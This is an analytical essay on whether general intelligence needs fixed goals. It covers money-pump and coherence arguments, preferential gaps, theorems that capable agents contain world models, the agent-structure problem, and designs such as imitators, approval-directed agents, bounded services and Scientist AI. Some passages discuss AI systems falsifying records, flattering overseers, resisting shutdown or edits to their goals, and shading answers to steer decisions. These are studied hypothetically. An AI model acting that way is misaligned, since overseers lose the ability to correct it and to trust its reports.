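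Language models that reason in writing provide some evidence that general intelligence does not require a fixed goal. They search for solutions in many domains and seem to take their goal mostly from the prompt. The evidence is limited, because these models still fail at much of what people can do and may have persistent objectives that no test has revealed. Training could also give a network a single fixed goal because pursuing it earned reward in every episode, but that would be a result of the training method and would not show that general intelligence requires such a goal. The argument from planning supports the need for goals within a task, including long-term goals when the task is long, but not for goals that stay the same across tasks.

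### A money pump

The argument from coherence starts with choices instead of plans. If a system chooses inconsistently, other people can get it to give up things it values for nothing. Advanced systems presumably won't let this happen, so they will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. The expected utility of an option X is

EU(X) = Σ P(o | X) × u(o),

where the sum covers the possible outcomes o, P(o | X) is the probability of each outcome under X, and u(o) is a number for how much the system values it. Many people have concluded from this that advanced systems will be goal-directed.

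Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. Suppose a trading program prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It will pay 1 coin to trade what it has for something it prefers. It starts with an apple and 10 coins.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Apple | 10 |
| 1 | Apple | Cherry | 9 |
| 2 | Cherry | Banana | 8 |
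| 3 | Banana | Apple | 7 |

After three trades, the program has the apple it started with and has lost 3 coins. If the dealer repeats the offers, the program will pay until it has no coins left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

No assignment of utilities fits these preferences. If u measures value in coins, each trade is worth the fee only if it raises u by more than 1. So u(cherry) − u(apple), u(banana) − u(cherry) and u(apple) − u(banana) must each be greater than 1. Their sum would be greater than 3, but the terms cancel, so the sum is 0. A program with consistent utilities might pay for a trade or two, but would stop once it had the fruit it valued most.

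Cycles like this can seem reasonable. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

The trading program could avoid this particular pump by planning ahead. Suppose it knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the sequence. It can predict that it would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with an apple and 7 coins. Refusing the second would leave it with a cherry and 9 coins, which it prefers. It therefore makes the first trade and refuses the second, so it pays 1 coin for a fruit it prefers to the one it started with.

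Gustafsson describes another pump that foresight doesn't prevent. The dealer first offers to let the program keep its apple for good if it pays 1 coin. If it refuses, it can swap the apple for a banana for free, and if it refuses that too, it can swap the apple for a cherry for free. At the last stage, the program would take the cherry. At the middle stage, it is therefore choosing between a banana and a cherry, and would take the banana. At the first stage, the choice is then between an apple with 9 coins and a banana with 10. The program prefers the apple by more than a coin, so it pays. It could have kept the apple for nothing by refusing every offer, but its preferences would have led it to swap the apple for the banana.

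### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah objected in 2018 that the argument from coherence can't establish goal-directedness, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The bottle cap's uninformative objective, doing what it in fact does, has an equivalent for every policy. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

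The policy gets the maximum utility at every step. A robot that only twitches because its motors run on random numbers therefore maximises a utility function. By the same reasoning, the trading program might value exactly the series of trades it made. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's reasoning to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed.

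An observer can't tell whether behaviour is wasteful without knowing what the system values. A person who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because they wanted the visit. Similarly, the Sokoban network incurred a small penalty for every step when it walked in circles, but the circling seemed to give it time for more computation.

Similarly, a system is exploitable only relative to a goal. One reader of Shah's work pointed out that a strong chess program is hard to exploit at chess, but would be easy to exploit if the players were secretly competing to have the most extra pawns after twenty moves.

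One response is to restrict what a utility function may refer to. If it could depend only on the fruit and coins the trader holds, the three trades would be wasteful. Gustafsson considers someone who claims to value "an apple when I could have had it free" differently from "an apple". He answers that two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. This preserves the money-pump argument, but it adds a substantive view about what it is rational to care about. AI developers can't assume that a system's preferences will fit that view.

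Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right, but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had suggested. He later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used but kept the general conclusion. Shah's objection succeeds as a point of logic, because the theorems describe how to choose well given some preferences, and an intelligent system need not have preferences about outcomes in the world.

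### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence changes how likely different behaviours are, even if it rules none of them out. Whether a system is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both couples are behaving the same way, but the second has a reason to settle the disagreement and drive off.

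Her example of an AI system is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes. If it only wants a better membership and more money but weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards. The assistant or its developers may notice and correct this, or a rival that wastes less may replace it.

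Grace expects such corrections to make a system more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on one value in that range. It is much less likely to become coherent by coming to love some intricate sequence of trades. Once it has settled on a value, it no longer undoes its own work, so it moves the world more effectively in one direction.

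She doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose between gambles in ways that no expected-utility function fits. Her argument also applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. In a discussion with her, Shah agreed that a system with weak goals has reason to develop strong ones, but he thought the gap came earlier, in the step from being intelligent to having even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary he approved, also states that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

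Training could fill that gap. A commenter on Shah's essay recently argued that almost any RL environment that rewards later outcomes will penalise strategies that go in circles. Such training would remove a preference for going in circles for its own sake. The commenter also cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents kept to a plan instead of acting on preferences that undid one another.

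A reply to this comment accepts that training of this kind can make outcomes matter to an AI system, but points out that this is a separate premise, which comes from facts about how developers train their systems and not from coherence theorems. The premise is plausible for systems trained heavily on tasks with checkable results. But rewards at the end of each episode penalise only the waste that lowers reward in that episode, so they push the system towards consistency within a task.

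The argument from coherence does not, however, give any reason to expect goals that are stable across tasks, unless the system already cares about something that spans them. Suppose an assistant spends a coin on Monday to swap one customer's banana for an apple, and a coin on Tuesday to swap another customer's apple for a banana. It has spent two coins to exchange fruit and exchange it back, but neither customer has lost anything they would rather have kept, and the assistant has no stake of its own. The spending counts as a failure only if the same preferences are supposed to govern both days.

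It also doesn't support the claim that general intelligence requires long-term goals, because a system could have consistent preferences about what happens before midnight and be indifferent to everything after.

### Incomplete preferences

The argument has another gap even if the agent has preferences over outcomes. It usually rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent's preferences fit some expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Continuity rules out options so good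 or bad that no change in probabilities can compensate for them.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that this theorem doesn't mention exploitation or needless loss. He goes through the other theorems that AI safety researchers have cited to claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk needless losses, and finds that none of them shows this. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

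Thornley concentrates on the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Karni and Vierø quote von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves as saying that it may even be more realistic to suppose that people sometimes can neither rank two options nor call them equally desirable.

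An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money through a series of trades, but its preferences don't force it to. It might swap the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that, leaving it a dollar poorer. Thornley describes a policy that prevents this loss. After turning down an option, the agent never chooses anything it likes less than that option. Having given up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. Thornley proves that an agent can always follow this policy without acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

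Gustafsson would object that a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, not on those the agent has already turned down. But Thornley wants to know what advanced AI systems will do, and a system that can remember the egg has a good reason to take it into account. Thornley's point seems stronger for predicting behaviour. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

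One critic tried to refute Thornley by deriving the missing axioms from a money pump. Thornley replied that the money pump rules out cyclic preferences but doesn't establish transitivity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C, so its preferences would be neither cyclic nor transitive.

Another critic observed that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences appears to place equal value on the options it first chose between. Its behaviour may therefore resemble that of an agent with complete preferences. This would make the two harder to distinguish in practice, although the first agent's underlying preferences would still be incomplete.

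Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect intelligent systems to maximise expected utility. It doesn't show that advanced systems will lack goals, because an agent's preferences can be strong even if they are incomplete. An agent might work hard to get both more eggs and more albums, but have no fixed rate at which it would exchange one for the other.

### Humans and animals

Every general intelligence we know of pursues goals. People want food, company, status and knowledge, and they plan how to get them. Apes, crows and other clever animals have less general intelligence, but they have goals too. If intelligence could exist without goals, we might expect to find an example.

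But evolution produced all these minds, and natural selection would have given them goals in any case. An animal that was good at solving problems but had no inclination to eat, avoid danger or reproduce would leave no descendants. We would therefore expect intelligent animals to have goals whether or not general intelligence requires them, so the fact that they have goals is little evidence for the requirement. Adding more species doesn't solve the problem, because even crows and apes, which developed much of their intelligence separately, did so under natural selection.

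Human behaviour also gives some support to the distinction between planning and having a goal of one's own. A person can use the same planning ability to find the best move for either side in a chess puzzle or to plan a journey for a stranger. But the person still has a reason for helping, such as kindness, curiosity or pay. Humans are therefore evidence that a planner can work towards goals it doesn't hold itself, but not that a planner can exist without any goals of its own.

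Evolved goals are also less unified than those of an ideal utility maximiser. People have many aims that they can't all satisfy at once, and they often settle for a mixture. They lose interest in old projects and take up new ones. Single-minded obsession tends to make people less effective in ordinary life, so if humans are the model for general intelligence, their example doesn't suggest that it needs a single fixed objective.

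The evolved examples give the most reason to expect goals that recur across tasks, because hunger and curiosity influence a person in very different situations. They give less reason to expect long-term goals, since many animals appear to plan only a short way ahead, and humans, who can plan for decades, often neglect the distant future. Even the recurring goals may reflect animals' need to keep themselves alive.

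A general system that didn't come from evolution would be much more informative. Language models are a partial example, since they never have to find food. But they learn from human writing and may have picked up human patterns of wanting along with human knowledge. Reinforcement learning may also give them goals. If a language model had lasting goals, researchers would still have to find out whether general intelligence required them or whether the model had acquired them from human text or reinforcement learning.

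## What theorems say a capable agent must contain

A theorem can cover every agent that meets its conditions, including agents that arose differently from animals and language models. The most relevant theorems concern world models, which hold the information an agent would need to predict the results of its actions. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour could come from reacting to the world without representing it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals, an observer can work out from the agent's choices alone how its environment behaves.

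People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 for a similar conclusion. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible never chooses at random. An agent that takes the same action in every state also never chooses at random, and its policy carries no information about the environment.

### Environments, goals and competence

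The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, which excludes Sokoban, where some pushes are irreversible. A world model here is a set of estimates of P for every combination of state, action and next state.

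The simplest goal is to bring about one of a chosen set of states or actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

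The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance. If d is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was trained and, unlike coherence theorems, doesn't require it to have consistent preferences.

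For any such agent, an observer can estimate each P with an error of no more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 for n = 11 and 0.07 for n = 101. An agent with d = 0.9 needs only a tenth of the best success rate, but its limit is also about 0.07 at n = 901. So even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If P = 0.01, the limit at n = 101 and d = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may act as if the event never happens.

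### Reading the odds from a choice

The proof gives the agent a goal that works like a bet. Suppose a robot has to push a sticky door, and each push gets it through with probability 0.3. It pushes ten times, returning to the door after each push. It achieves its goal if it first presses a red button and then gets through at most k times, or if it first presses a blue button and then gets through more than k times.

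| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Blue |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Blue |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, so the observer estimates P as 3/10. The observer can work this out from which button the robot presses, without watching it push the door. A less competent robot, with d = 0.5, may press the wrong button if that button is at least half as likely to succeed as the right one. It could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

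Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the outcome, and the button adds one more, so ten pushes make a goal of depth 21. Deeper goals allow more pushes and therefore a more precise estimate. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole world model. Although the theorem is stated for all goals of depth n, the proof only requires the agent to be competent at a small set of goals like these.

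A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next step. Suppose a robot wants a green light to come on immediately and can pull either of two levers. It may need to know which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work. If the levers are equally good, either choice is optimal, whether the light comes on 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot use even a perfect agent of this kind to narrow down any transition probability.

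"Immediate" here means the next step, not the current episode. The first theorem can therefore still apply to a policy that is indifferent to later episodes, in which case the policy would need a world model.

### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, and the team trained ten agents for each amount. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

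| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals hardly helped with agents that had only 500 steps of experience, presumably because those agents' own estimates were poor. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover these results. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the bound, where n is the goal depth that the agents could handle well on average.

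These agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from their exploration. The procedure had no access to this model and inferred it from their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether a network trained by ordinary deep RL, without a built-in model, acquires one.

### Random choices and hidden states

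Real policies often choose actions at random, and real agents rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to both cases and reduces the range of goals the agent must be able to handle.

Random choice weakens the evidence because guessing works fairly well on either-or goals. The chances in each row of the door table add up to 1, so a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so a robot with d = 0.5 could know nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires d to be less than 0.5. If the goals involve m attempts, which makes their depth 2m + 1, the error is at most

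√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − d) / (1 − 2d)).

For P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and 50 attempts, this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for an agent that doesn't randomise. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√m, but L grows without limit as d approaches 0.5.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive, since such an agent can never tell where it is. The bound still holds because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it as often as required. The agent needs knowledge only for its first decision, which is which button to press.

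This works because the goals refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent must be good at achieving goals even without knowing it has achieved them. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that can't tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also be false if the agent preferred to reach goals quickly, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. The extension is therefore less reassuring about realistic agents than its title suggests.

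The third improvement is simpler goals. Ten pushes have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and the original goals assign each sequence to one of two buttons. With 50 pushes there are about 10^15 sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as getting through the door once or failing several times in a row.

Suppose a perfect robot prefers trying for three failures in a row to trying for one success, but prefers trying for one success to trying for four failures in a row. The first choice implies that (1 − P)³ is at least P, so P is at most about 0.32. The second implies that P is at least (1 − P)⁴, so P is at least about 0.28. These two choices put P close to its true value of 0.3. With these goals, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n. The proof covers agents that don't randomise and have d below 0.5, though Cifuentes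 thinks this limit on d is probably unnecessary.

### What does not follow

In all these theorems, the agent receives its goal as an input. The door robot will try for many successes or for few, depending on the request, and the theorems don't cover what it would do without one. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which produces a policy from a goal and a world model, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their own procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal, so the observer has to know the goal already.

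The theorem therefore assumes that the agent is competent at pursuing goals, and can't show that the agent has a goal of its own. It supports the view that a general agent must know a great deal about its environment. That knowledge would be equally useful to an agent with a permanent goal and one that adopts a new goal with every request.

It also doesn't follow that the agent uses the world model to plan. The last column of the door table is a small policy, which lists the button to press for each k. The observer can infer from its switch from blue to red that P is about 0.3, but a robot that looked up the button would never predict anything. In principle, someone could write out any agent's whole policy as a table. The table would make the same choices as the agent, so the observer would recover the same world model from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof establishes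 only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose.

Whoever filled in the table probably needed to know the odds, but they could have used that knowledge then, so that the robot didn't have to use it when acting. Training might likewise take the odds into account before a network acts. We still need experiments on the network's internal activity, like those on the Sokoban network, to find out whether the network itself looks ahead.

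General intelligence also involves coping with changes in the environment. Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem, proved by two of them, that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a lamp lights whenever a motor hums. An agent that only has to pursue new goals can predict both without knowing which causes which. If someone might disconnect the lamp, the agent needs to know whether that would stop the motor. Adapting to changes therefore requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals, but this theorem, too, is about the agent's knowledge rather than its own goals.

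### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

A stronger theorem would show that capable agents contain a planner as well as a world model. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question now called the agent-structure problem. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) explains a version for which another researcher had offered a prize. The claim is that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability should approach 1 as systems get larger or optimise more powerfully.

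The word "robustly" is important. One commenter imagined a computer that waits 24 hours and then runs a prepared program to take over machines across the internet, affecting distant parts of the world without modelling them or planning. Another replied that the program would stop working as soon as someone fixed the security flaw it relied on, whereas a planner could look for a different flaw.

Wentworth uses "search" to mean a largely self-contained part of the system that exchanges information with the rest in a limited way and can consult a separate world model. It need not try every possible action. A network can learn to search without meeting this definition. In the Sokoban network, the same channels hold the routes and carry the evidence against them, so it would be hard to separate the world model from the search.

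A commenter also argued that, for any agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, one can build another that mixes the two steps. The second agent would keep a rough plan, generate a few possible models of the world, improve the plan slightly against them, and repeat. Given enough time, it would arrive at the same plan without ever storing an overall picture of the world. It would generally need more computation, so the commenter suggested trying to prove that the most efficient agents do keep modelling and planning separate.

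The same commenter gave an example in which greater efficiency does lead to separation. A computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that collected the most resources, and makes more like them. The robots improve slowly, and it is hard to identify a world model or a planner in this process. Engineers could speed it up by training a network to predict how well any design would do, then searching for designs with good predictions. The new version has an obvious world model and search. However, the commenter suspected that this is just one way to organise information for action, and that engineers happen to like it.

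### Why the size of the agent matters

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) tries to state the question mathematically. His working definition of agent structure is a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to select among those outcomes. He imagines running every possible policy in a large class of environments and keeping those that perform well enough by time t and can be described within some length limit. He hopes that, as t and the required performance increase, the remaining policies will all come close to having this structure.

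The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, for example, a system could pass the test just by following one wall. Altair says that his proposal is not yet even a conjecture, because he hasn't defined several of its main terms, including the degree of agent structure. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, also calls it "pre-formal".

One of the weaker results he suggested was that successful policies would contain a model of their environment. Richens and colleagues proved a version of this a year later. Their theorem covers the information in the first of his three parts, but the values come from outside the agent, and the theorem doesn't show whether the agent contains a planner.

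The limit on length excludes a giant lookup table, which lists the right action for every possible history of observations. Suppose the maze robot sees only whether each of the four squares next to it is open or blocked. It has 16 possible observations, so an episode of 100 steps has up to 16^100 possible histories, or about 10^120. Nobody could build a table that large, but it exists as a mathematical object and performs perfectly. Without the limit, it would be a counterexample to the claim that good behaviour always implies agent structure.

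*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post written during a fellowship that Altair ran, calculates the minimum size of a lookup table. A table that stores N inputs and N outputs, all different, needs at least 2N log₂(2N) bits even with the best compression. For 1,000 inputs, that is about 22,000 bits, so a 20,000-bit program that answers all 1,000 correctly is too small to be such a table. Tables with only a few different outputs can be smaller. A table that gives one of four moves, each equally often, for two million different positions would need about 50 million bits, compared with about 42 million for the Sokoban network's 1.3 million weights at 32 bits each.

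A theorem that good behaviour requires separate parts for modelling and planning would probably need to limit both the length of the agent's program and its running time. A limit on length alone doesn't exclude a slow agent that mixes modelling with planning, since its program may still be short. A limit on running time alone would count against that agent, but not against a lookup table, which is fast.

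Even together, the two limits might not guarantee planning. The post calls its result a "very weak" theorem because a program that isn't a table need not be a planner. For example, a program could square the last digit of a number by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a list of ten. A commenter pointed out that almost all real programs mix calculation with stored answers, and that which algorithm a system runs usually matters more than whether it is a table. Wall-following would also satisfy both limits without planning.

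## General systems designed without goals of their own

One working example of a general system with no goals of its own would refute the claim that general intelligence requires them. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, argues that even an intelligent algorithm can select actions without searching over them and rating their consequences. He lists several kinds of system that might be general without pursuing one long-term goal. He claims only that nobody knows enough to rule these systems out, and doesn't claim to know how to build one.

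Stopping a run of infections on a hospital ward is a useful task for comparing the designs. A person or program has to work out the cause, think of measures, predict their effects and choose which to use. If a design leaves that choice to a person or another program, it may have moved the goal-directed part instead of removing it.

### Imitating people

An imitator receives what a person would see and predicts what that person would do. Trained on records of an experienced doctor's work, it would take in the ward's test results and output the orders the doctor would probably give. It needs no measure of how many patients are infected. If it could imitate the doctor in any situation, it would be as general as the doctor. Shah once gave an imitator as an example of an agent that is not goal-directed.

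Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety and decision theory, was not convinced. If a new bacterium survived the usual disinfectant, the records would contain no response to copy, and the doctor would compare the remaining options by how well they were likely to work. Wei Dai could not see how an imitator would predict the doctor's choice without doing the same sort of computation. An imitator that couldn't do this would fail in unfamiliar situations, so it would not be general.

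This is a strong objection to treating imitation as a way to avoid learned search. Other networks might use a planner only to forecast what people will do, but an imitator's forecast is also its action, so any planning behind the forecast also affects what the imitator does.

Shah replied that people are not entirely goal-directed, so a faithful imitator would not be either. He also thought that an assistant that takes its goals from a person is a different case, because if the person switches from pursuing X to pursuing Y and the assistant follows, the assistant was never really directed at X. Such an assistant would also lack some of the usual instrumental sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, which help with almost any goal. Shah suggested that his concern might be whether a system pursues a goal that isn't defined in terms of someone else's.

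Another participant asked what would make the assistant switch. If a network was trained while the doctor was fighting infections and its weights were then fixed, it would presumably keep fighting infections after the doctor turned to cutting costs. Shah said he had been imagining a system that keeps learning from the person. His reply therefore applies to the network together with its continuing training, not to the network alone.

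It also depends on the assistant being unsure what the person wants. Shah cited a mathematical analysis called the off-switch game. Suppose an assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that its planned treatment is worth 10 to the doctor and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the assistant waits, and the doctor switches it off only when the treatment is harmful, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the switch enabled. It loses that reason if it is certain about the treatment or if the doctor is unreliable. Waiting for a doctor who presses the switch at random half the time is worth only 2.

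An assistant that reasons this way does have an objective, which is to give the doctor what the doctor wants. In the comments on his essay, Shah placed such systems between those that maximise a known utility function, which he called clearly goal-directed, and those that maximise no simple utility function. A plain imitator also copies the sub-goals it has seen, so if the doctor stockpiles antibiotics, the imitator will too. Shah expected that a good imitator would seek more evidence before acquiring a resource it had never seen the doctor acquire, but he said that the imitation methods of the time would extrapolate unpredictably.

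Imitators also improve differently from goal-directed systems. A more capable doctor would get better at achieving the doctor's own aims, whereas a more capable imitator should only reproduce the doctor more accurately. So an imitator could be a general system whose goals all belong to somebody else. But it is weak evidence that a system can be general without goal-directed computation, because an imitator gets its generality by reproducing that computation.

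### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly an overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. On the ward, the options might be to change the disinfectant, close the ward or alter the infection records. An agent that minimised recorded infections might alter the records, but an approval-directed agent would avoid this if it correctly predicted that Hugh would disapprove.

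The agent searches through possible actions and ranks them, so a network that had learned to work this way could be a mesa-optimiser. But the agent ranks actions by its estimate of Hugh's opinion of them, and predicted outcomes affect the ranking only as far as they matter to Hugh. If he cares only about infections, the agent will behave much like one that has the goal of reducing infections. If his standards change and the agent's estimates change to match, its behaviour will change too.

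Such an agent also has no built-in reason to make Hugh more approving. Suppose it could send him a flattering report that would make him rate its later work more generously. An agent whose goal was high ratings over the long term would have a reason to send the report. An approval-directed agent estimates how much Hugh would approve of sending it, and he would probably object.

Shah compared approval direction to imitating an unusual person who deliberates at length before every action. Another participant suggested that approval direction allows creative actions that the overseer would approve of but not have thought of, and was unsure whether imitation does the same. Someone replied that some broader kinds of imitation learning could also produce such actions. Wei Dai thought approval direction seemed much riskier than the narrower kinds of imitation, because the agent searches for whatever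 scores highest on an imperfect estimate. Suppose the estimate wrongly gives a top rating to one harmful action in 1,000. An agent that considers 10,000 harmful actions will find about ten with that rating. A person who thinks of five harmful actions would find one with that rating only about 0.5% of the time.

Shah asked whether predicting a person's behaviour would suffer from the same errors. Wei Dai answered that people don't search hard enough to reach actions outside the range they can judge safely. This may also limit how general the agent can be. If a plan is too complicated for Hugh to evaluate even after long thought, his approval is a poor guide to whether it works.

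An approval-directed agent would be a counterexample to the claim that a general system must have its own lasting goal for the world, but it would not show that a system can be general without search or without a way to rank options.

### Collections of bounded services

In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, an approach that spreads general ability over many separate systems. In Shah's description, the services work together on hard problems, and each can have a bounded task that it completes within an episode. One service might receive a goal and produce a plan for the next hour. Another would carry out the next step and leave instructions for whatever follows. The planner chooses plans by their outcomes and may be goal-directed for that hour, but no service needs a goal that extends beyond it.

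Ending the infections might take months, so the instructions passed from hour to hour would have to record the aim and the progress so far. If a delivery of disinfectant fails in the third week, the next planner reads the notes and looks for another supplier. An outside observer would best predict events at the hospital by assuming that the combined system was trying to end the infections. By the behavioural definition, long-term goal-directedness has reappeared in that system, although no part of it has a goal that lasts more than an hour.

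Keeping the long-term goal in the notes still matters because people can read it there, and if someone replaced "end the infections" with "cut costs", the next planner would work on costs. Whether the services would resist such an edit depends on how developers train them. If developers reward a planner for the success of its own hour, it gets no extra reward for protecting the notes for next week. If they reward it for the success of the whole project, it might get more reward by stopping people from changing the notes. Shah acknowledges that the services could be described as optimising their total reward over all time, and says this is not the version he wants.

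A person could also supply the long-term direction. Shah imagined someone deciding each morning what an AI system should do, with the system planning no further than the end of the day. He thought this could be extremely powerful, but was careful not to call it safe. In either arrangement, general ability doesn't have to come from one component with a long-term goal. If a task takes months, however, something in the whole arrangement has to keep track of the aim.

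### Scientist AI

The most detailed of these proposals comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into three properties: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals. The paper calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, and so is a classifier that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class as on another. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no such preference.

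Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories of what caused the observed data, and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories T:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

The hospital might ask whether a new disinfectant will harm patients. If a theory with a weight of 0.7 gives a 1% chance of harm and a rival with a weight of 0.3 gives a 50% chance, the answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 15.7%. A system that used only the leading theory would answer 1%. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions, and somebody else decides what to do with the answer.

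In principle, the system selects theories by how well they explain the data and never selects answers by their effects. It would do a good deal of searching, but over explanations rather than actions.

Critics doubt that predicting and acting are so clearly distinct. In an online discussion of the paper *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, one commenter described a network that classifies chess moves by quality and becomes a player once someone treats its outputs as moves. The grandmaster-strength transformer trained on Stockfish's ratings plays this way.

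Another participant replied that agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause particular outcomes. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, should base its answers on what is true, regardless of how people will respond to them. If the hospital will adopt the disinfectant whenever the estimated risk is below 5%, a system with the goal of getting it adopted might answer 4%. The oracle would answer 15.7% whatever the hospital's rule was. The two systems therefore behave differently, even if people act on the answers of both.

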